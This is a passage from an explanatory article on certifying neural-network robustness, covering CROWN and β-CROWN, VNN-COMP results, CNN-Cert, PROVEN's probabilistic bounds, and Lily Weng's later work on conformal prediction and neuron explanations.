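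The other limit comes from relaxing each neuron separately. Linear programming can relax a neuron more tightly than a pair of lines can, by requiring the neuron's output to be at least 0, at least its input, and no higher than the upper line. These conditions define a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u.

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter studied this linear program's dual, a companion problem in which every feasible solution gives a valid lower bound on the original. Weng and colleagues noted that one choice of dual variables leads to exactly the same layer-by-layer procedure as Fast-Lin. Weng's group had chosen parallel lines for speed, while Wong and Kolter had a different justification. Zhang reports that Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that CROWN's free slopes also correspond to dual variables. Optimising the slopes can therefore raise the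 bound as far as the linear program's optimum, but no further if the limits l and u stay the same.

The second toy network has already reached this ceiling. At the point (0, −1), the first ReLU's output is 0. The second ReLU's input is 1, but its upper line allows an output of 1.5. The relaxed margin there is 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1, so no choice of lower slopes can prove a lower bound above 0.1, although the true minimum is 0.6.

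The limit was equally clear on the MNIST network 2 × [20]. Weng and colleagues solved the linear programs in full at every layer and obtained an average bound of 0.0319, which is about 41% of the exact value and only slightly above Fast-Lin's 0.0309. Better slopes could therefore have closed very little of the gap to the exact value.

### Splitting cases

A way past this ceiling is to split an unstable neuron into its two cases, as Reluplex does, and bound each case separately. In the second toy network, it is enough to split the second ReLU:

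- If x1 ≥ x2, this ReLU equals x1 − x2. With CROWN's lower line for the first ReLU, g(x) ≥ 1.6 + (x1 + x2 + 1) − (x1 − x2) = 2.6 + 2·x2, which is at least 0.6.
- If x1 ≤ x2, this ReLU is zero, and g(x) ≥ 1.6 + (x1 + x2 + 1), which is also at least 0.6.

One split raises CROWN's lower bound from −0.4 to the exact minimum. In a larger network, a verifier keeps splitting the cases it can't yet prove. This strategy, known as branch and bound, can still take exponential time in the worst case.

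The calculation above minimised each expression over the whole ball and ignored the condition that defines the case. The resulting bound is valid but can be looser than necessary, and in some networks the search never finishes. Shiqi Wang, Huan Zhang, Kaidi Xu and colleagues solved this with β-CROWN, which adds the conditions to the bound as extra terms with adjustable weights. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines optimised slopes, these extra terms and branch and bound. Given enough time, it can settle cases that CROWN alone leaves open, and it processes many cases in parallel on graphics cards. Zhang estimates that bound propagation, the method behind CROWN, is about 100 times faster than linear programming, which is about 100 times faster than exact mixed-integer programming.

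### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare these tools every year at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). α,β-CROWN, from a team co-led by Huan Zhang, came first of 13 tools in 2026 and had won every year from 2021 to 2025. A recent addition to it, described in *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues), uses linear constraints to shrink the region the verifier has to search.

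The runner-up, Vibecheck, also optimises ReLU slopes, as α-CROWN does. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits a neuron. It finished ninth, ahead of four entries, at least one of which was an unfinished early version.

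The original CROWN now serves partly to filter out easy problems. For the CIFAR-100 and vision transformer benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that CROWN or a similar method could verify. The CIFAR-100 networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 because the team reduced the number of layers and attention heads to make verification manageable. The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 problems allow changes to only one pixel.

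Another benchmark uses the aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. Some properties of these networks originally took days to verify, and the competition now allows 116 seconds for each. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how engineers can run α,β-CROWN on them from MATLAB.

The difficulty of proving a property also depends on how the network is written. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's ReluSplitter rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. We may therefore learn little about the function itself from a weak certificate.

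Even a proved bound relies on correct software. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round their results, an objection Goodfellow raised against CLEVER. Programs can also contain bugs. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Its SoundnessBench problems include hidden adversarial examples that standard attacks struggle to find, so a tool that claims to prove robustness where such an example exists is wrong.

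Kaulen also measured how often α,β-CROWN fails to reach an answer within 1,000 seconds per image on networks trained to be certifiable. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

| CIFAR network and ε | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN-7, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
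| CNN-7, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide CNN-7, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

The smaller radius, 2/255, is about 0.0078, more than four times CROWN's average certificate on the seven-layer CIFAR network in 2018. Part of the difference comes from training, since the 2018 network had no defence. At this radius the wide network has the lower certified accuracy but more than twice as many undecided images. If all the undecided images turned out to be robust, the wide network would have the higher robust accuracy, 74.61% against 72.62%, so these results don't show which of the two networks is more robust.

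## Convolutional networks, random noise and Weng's research after MIT

Fast-Lin and CROWN work on fully connected networks, in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer, but most image classifiers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, so each neuron depends on only a small patch. CNN-Cert adapts the linear bounds to this structure. PROVEN uses the same bounds to estimate how likely random noise is to change the network's answer.

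### How CNN-Cert bounds a convolutional network

Fast-Lin can certify a convolutional network if each layer is rewritten as an ordinary matrix, but nearly all of that matrix's entries are zero. The smallest MNIST network that Boopathy and colleagues tested applies five 3 × 3 filters to a 28 × 28 image, which gives 3,380 outputs. The filters contain 45 weights, while the equivalent matrix has about 2.65 million entries, of which only about 30,000 can be nonzero.

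CNN-Cert never builds this matrix. Like Fast-Lin and CROWN, it bounds each activation function with lines. This multiplies each filter weight by the slope of a line, so the bound on a neuron is still a weighted sum over a small patch. Substituting the previous layer gives a weighted sum over a slightly larger patch, since a 3 × 3 filter applied across a 3 × 3 patch uses 5 × 5 values from the layer before. The slopes differ from neuron to neuron, so CNN-Cert stores separate weights for each position.

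For m layers with n filters of width k and an image of width r, computing time grows in proportion to r²m⁶k⁴n³. For the equivalent fully connected network, it grows in proportion to r⁶m²n³. The fully connected network therefore takes longer by a factor of (r/mk)⁴, an advantage that shrinks as the depth times the filter width approaches the width of the image. With 3 × 3 filters on MNIST, the advantage disappears at around nine layers, ignoring constant factors.

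CNN-Cert also handles three other common components:

- Batch normalisation rescales and shifts values by constants fixed during training. This is already linear, so it adds no error to the bound.
- A residual block adds its own input to the output of its convolutions. CNN-Cert bounds the convolutions as usual and adds 1 to the coefficient of the matching input, which is also exact.
- Max-pooling keeps the largest of a small group of values. CNN-Cert discards any value that can never be the largest, then places one linear function above the maximum and another below it.

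Suppose a max-pooling layer takes the larger of two values, a and b, each between 0 and 1. CNN-Cert's formulas bound the output above by ½(a + b) + ½ and below by ½(a + b). These two functions are always 0.5 apart, so pooling loosens the bound much as an unstable neuron does.

### Speed and tightness

Boopathy and colleagues reported speed-ups of up to 17 times over Fast-Lin, 11 times over CROWN and 366 times over Dual-LP, a method based on the linear-programming dual. The table shows the comparisons behind these figures. All three networks classify MNIST digits and have five filters per layer, and each result is an average over 10 images.

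| Network and norm | Compared with | CNN-Cert time | Other method's time | CNN-Cert bound | Other method's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, ℓ1 | Fast-Lin | 0.26 s | 4.43 s | 0.5061 | 0.4372 |
| 8 layers, ℓ∞ | CROWN | 18.27 s | 208.21 s | 0.0237 | 0.0237 |
| 4 layers, ℓ∞ | Dual-LP | 2.33 s | 853.20 s | 0.0491 | 0.0456 |

Much of CNN-Cert's speed gain over Fast-Lin came from skipping multiplications by zero. Boopathy and colleagues wrote a version of Fast-Lin that also skips them, which reduced CNN-Cert's speed-up from 17-fold to 9.6-fold. On an eight-layer MNIST network with 20 filters per layer, the improved Fast-Lin was faster than CNN-Cert, which took about seven minutes per image.

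CNN-Cert's bounds are tighter because it uses more accurate lines, not because of its convolutional form. With the same lines, CNN-Cert and CROWN give the same certificate. For tanh networks, CNN-Cert's lines are more accurate than CROWN's, and its certificates were up to 260% larger.

The certificates were still far below the distances at which attacks succeeded. For LeNet, a small convolutional network with pooling, the average ℓ∞ certificate was 0.0120 and the average attack distance was 0.1705. For a seven-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 0.0003 and 0.4773, and each certificate took about an hour and a half to compute. On the two-layer MNIST network, even the layer-by-layer method of Szegedy and colleagues gave a larger ℓ1 bound than CNN-Cert (0.9868 versus 0.3266), although its bounds were smaller than CNN-Cert's on networks with three or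 more layers.

Boopathy and colleagues suggested that CNN-Cert could help researchers search for more robust architectures. They noted that LeNet's certificate was much larger without pooling, at 0.0273. But removing pooling also reduced the attack distance from 0.1705 to 0.1240, so the network may have become easier to certify rather than more robust. The evidence on batch normalisation is clearer, because in a four-layer network it reduced both the certificate, from 0.0492 to 0.0105, and the attack distance, from 0.1488 to 0.0785.

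### PROVEN: from the worst case to a probability

The certificates described so far cover the worst change in the perturbation ball. Rounding errors and background noise are unlikely to produce that change, so PROVEN calculates a lower bound on the probability that the network's answer stays the same.

Suppose h(x) is the linear function that CROWN places below the margin g(x). Whenever h is positive, g is positive too. For a randomly perturbed input X, therefore,

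P(g(X) > 0) ≥ P(h(X) > 0).

The left-hand side is hard to compute because g is a whole neural network, but the right-hand side involves only a weighted sum of the inputs.

The small network from the first section has a minimum distortion of 1.05 in ℓ∞, so no method can certify it at ε = 1.2. CROWN's lower bound there is

h(x) = 0.9 − ½(x1 − x2),

which falls to −0.3 at the corner (1.2, −1.2). Now suppose that x1 and x2 are independent and that each is uniformly distributed between −1.2 and 1.2. The possible inputs form a square with an area of 5.76. The bound is positive unless x1 − x2 is at least 1.8, which happens only in a triangle at that corner with an area of 0.18. The guaranteed probability is therefore 1 − 0.18/5.76, or 96.9%. The margin itself is negative only where x1 − x2 exceeds 2.1, a triangle with an area of 0.045, so the true probability of an unchanged answer is 99.2%.

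An exact calculation like this is difficult with hundreds of pixels. For independent noise that is symmetric and limited to ±ε in each coordinate, Weng and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded variables is likely to stray from its mean:

P(h(X) > 0) ≥ 1 − exp(−h(x0)² / (2ε²‖a‖₂²)).

Here a is the vector of h's coefficients, and h(x0) must be positive. In the small network, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a probability of only 43%. It is more useful with many inputs, because independent changes to them partly cancel out. The worst case depends on the ℓ1 norm of a, while Hoeffding's inequality uses the ℓ2 norm, which is 28 times smaller if 784 pixels have equal coefficients.

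The second noise model is Gaussian, with or without correlation between pixels. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, but h is a valid bound only inside the ball, so the researchers kept the standard deviation to at most a third of the radius. The noise in a single pixel then stays within the radius 99.7% of the time. But if 784 independent pixels all have the largest permitted standard deviation, the chance that all of them stay within the radius is only about 12%. The Gaussian figures are therefore approximations, not strict guarantees.

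The table shows how much the average radius grew for ReLU networks with bounded noise when the researchers accepted 99.99% probability instead of certainty.

| Network | Gain over Fast-Lin | Gain over CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × [20] | 61.4% | 78.9% |
| MNIST, 2 × [1024] | 23.0% | 76.1% |
| MNIST, 4 × [1024] | 2.1% | 33.9% |
| CIFAR, 5 × [2048] | 1.6% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR, 7 × [1024] | 1.6% | 10.6% |

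The gains are small for deep networks because h has to lie below the margin throughout the larger ball, and the relaxation loosens as the ball grows. On the five-layer CIFAR network with Fast-Lin's lines, the radius was 0.00186 at both 99.99% and 5%. At about that radius, h approaches zero even at the original image, so accepting more risk increases the radius by almost nothing.

Each probability covers only one rival class, so with nine rivals the total chance of a changed answer could be nine times as large, or 0.09%. The paper describes the noise in these experiments as limited to the worst-case radius. Noise that small can never change the answer, so the larger radii are informative only if the noise limit grew with them, as the theorem assumes.

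PROVEN's guarantee doesn't cover adversaries, because they don't pick changes at random. In the small network at ε = 1.2, fewer than 1% of inputs change the answer, but an attacker can choose one that does, (1.2, −1.2). Randomized smoothing also uses random noise, but it averages a model's output over many noisy copies of the input. This average changes slowly enough to give a guarantee against any change within a given ℓ2 distance, including one that an adversary chose. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) builds on randomized smoothing.

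### Robustness research at UC San Diego

After receiving the doctorate, Weng spent a year at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and then became an assistant professor at the University of California San Diego, according to the biography *Dr. Lily Weng*. *Towards Trustworthy Deep Learning* (Weng, 2024), a summary of a talk at the AAAI-24 conference, divides Weng's research into robust machine learning and interpretable machine learning.

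Weng traced the first part directly to the work at MIT. The summary covers CLEVER and CNN-Cert, then SingleProp, a 2021 training method that approximates linear verification bounds to make networks more robust. Weng reported that it trained networks up to 13.5 times faster than earlier methods based on such bounds.

The same part of Weng's research includes work on conformal prediction, which returns a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method scores each class by how poorly it fits the input, and uses labelled examples to find a threshold that 90% of the correct classes' scores fall below. For a new input, it returns every class that scores below the threshold. An adversarial change to the input can push the correct class's score above the threshold, so that the set leaves it out.

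In 2021, Asaf Gendler, Weng, Daniel and Yaniv Romano proposed a defence based on randomized smoothing. They averaged the scores over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, transformed the averages, and raised the threshold by ε/σ, the most that a change of ℓ2 size ε could add to a transformed score. Yan and colleagues later found that the guarantee was flawed because its proof used the exact average over all possible noise. A computer can only estimate this average from samples, and the method didn't account for the sampling error.

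CLEVER also relies on a number estimated from samples, but here the researchers could fix the proof to account for sampling error. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and the method draws the noise itself, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds this error.

With the corrected guarantee and the original scores, the method returned all 10 classes on CIFAR-10 and all 1,000 on ImageNet, sets that are always correct but useless. Yan and colleagues then reshaped the scores so that fewer of them lay just above the threshold. For changes of up to 0.125 in ℓ2, the average set on CIFAR-10 shrank to 2.3 classes. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 0.25 and a tighter inequality, it shrank to 59 classes. The 90% guarantee holds on average over inputs, so unlike Fast-Lin, the method doesn't certify any particular image.

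### Explaining what neurons respond to

In the second part of her research, Weng studies what happens inside a network. CLIP-Dissect, from 2023, automatically describes individual neurons in image classifiers. It records how strongly a neuron responds to each image in a collection called the probing dataset, and uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to estimate how well each candidate concept fits the same images. It then describes the neuron with the concept whose scores across the images are most similar to the neuron's responses. Earlier tools needed images that people had labelled with concepts. Weng reported that CLIP-Dissect works without them, runs 10 to 200 times faster and gives more accurate descriptions.

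Weng's group used CLIP-Dissect to build the label-free concept bottleneck model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as "striped" or "has wings", and uses only those predictions to choose a class. The label-free version converts an existing network into one without needing data labelled with concepts. Weng described it as the first such model to scale to ImageNet and said it keeps high accuracy.

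De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about the accuracy of models of this type. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, they argue that concepts chosen in advance may not suit the task. They say that such models are often much less accurate than ordinary networks once researchers control for information leakage, which occurs when concept scores carry extra information about the class. Their alternative takes its concepts from what an ordinary network has already learned.

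In the AAAI-24 summary, Weng presents interpretability as a response to the labour of inspecting and labelling neurons by hand, and doesn't derive it from the thesis. Automatic, quantitative evaluation may still be a common theme, since CLEVER scores robustness without running attacks and CLIP-Dissect describes neurons without human labels. Weng connects robustness and interpretability more directly in a later project, "Interpretable Neural Network models with Robustness Guarantees", for which she received a National Science Foundation award, according to UC San Diego's *Making Everyday AI Safe and Trustworthy*.

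CLIP-Dissect does not prove that its descriptions are right, so their value depends on how researchers test them. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) examined 18 metrics for testing such descriptions. One of their examples is a neuron that responds only to pets. In a common test, people look at the images that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether the description fits. "Animal" is too broad, but it fits all of these images and gets the same perfect score as "pet". The opposite test checks whether images of the concept activate the neuron, and it gives a perfect score to "dog", which is too narrow.

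The researchers turned these two errors into sanity checks. They started with the correct concept labels for each neuron, then either deleted half of them at random or added as many false ones. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in every test. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score, intersection over union (IoU) and the area under the precision-recall curve. The researchers call the checks necessary but not sufficient.

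The results also affect Weng's earlier work. The paper lists the human evaluation of CLIP-Dissect as a close variant of the test that can't distinguish "pet" from "animal". That test failed the added-labels check on every neuron. The similarity measure that CLIP-Dissect uses to choose descriptions gave inconclusive results. The claim that CLIP-Dissect is more accurate than its predecessors therefore needs support from better metrics. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), from another group, criticises current methods for assuming that generated concepts are accurate, and adds a step to verify them.

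Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, returned to mathematical guarantees. They treated the choice of a description as a statistical estimate based on the probing dataset. If the similarity measure is accuracy, meaning the share of images on which neuron and concept agree, then with probability 1 − δ the measured similarity of every candidate is within

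r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n)

of its true value, where |C| is the number of candidate concepts and n the number of images. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 5%, r is about 0.023. The chosen concept is then at most 0.046 less similar to the neuron than the best candidate.

Accuracy gave the tightest guarantee in their simulations, but it is one of the metrics that failed both sanity checks. IoU passed both, but it is computed only from images where the neuron is active or the concept is present. If 600 of the 10,000 images qualify, r rises to about 0.094.

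A second result gives a set of likely concepts for each neuron instead of just one. The method resamples the probing dataset 100 times, repeats the identification each time and collects the most frequent answers. The guarantee assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and scores higher than all others by a fixed amount. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images. On an ImageNet classifier, CLIP-Dissect's answers varied more than those of Network Dissection, an older tool that relies on labelled images. The CLIP-Dissect answers also included abstract terms such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

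These guarantees are closer to PROVEN's than to Fast-Lin's because they concern images drawn at random from the same source as the probing dataset and allow for a small chance of error. Even when they hold, the best candidate may describe the neuron poorly.

Weng's recent papers also cover language models. The bibliography *Tsui-Wei Weng* lists two from 2025 on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. ThinkEdit is about editing a model's weights to prevent overly short reasoning, and ReFIne is about making the reasoning reliable, faithful and interpretable. In April 2026 Weng co-organised *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, a workshop on interpretability, robustness and safety.
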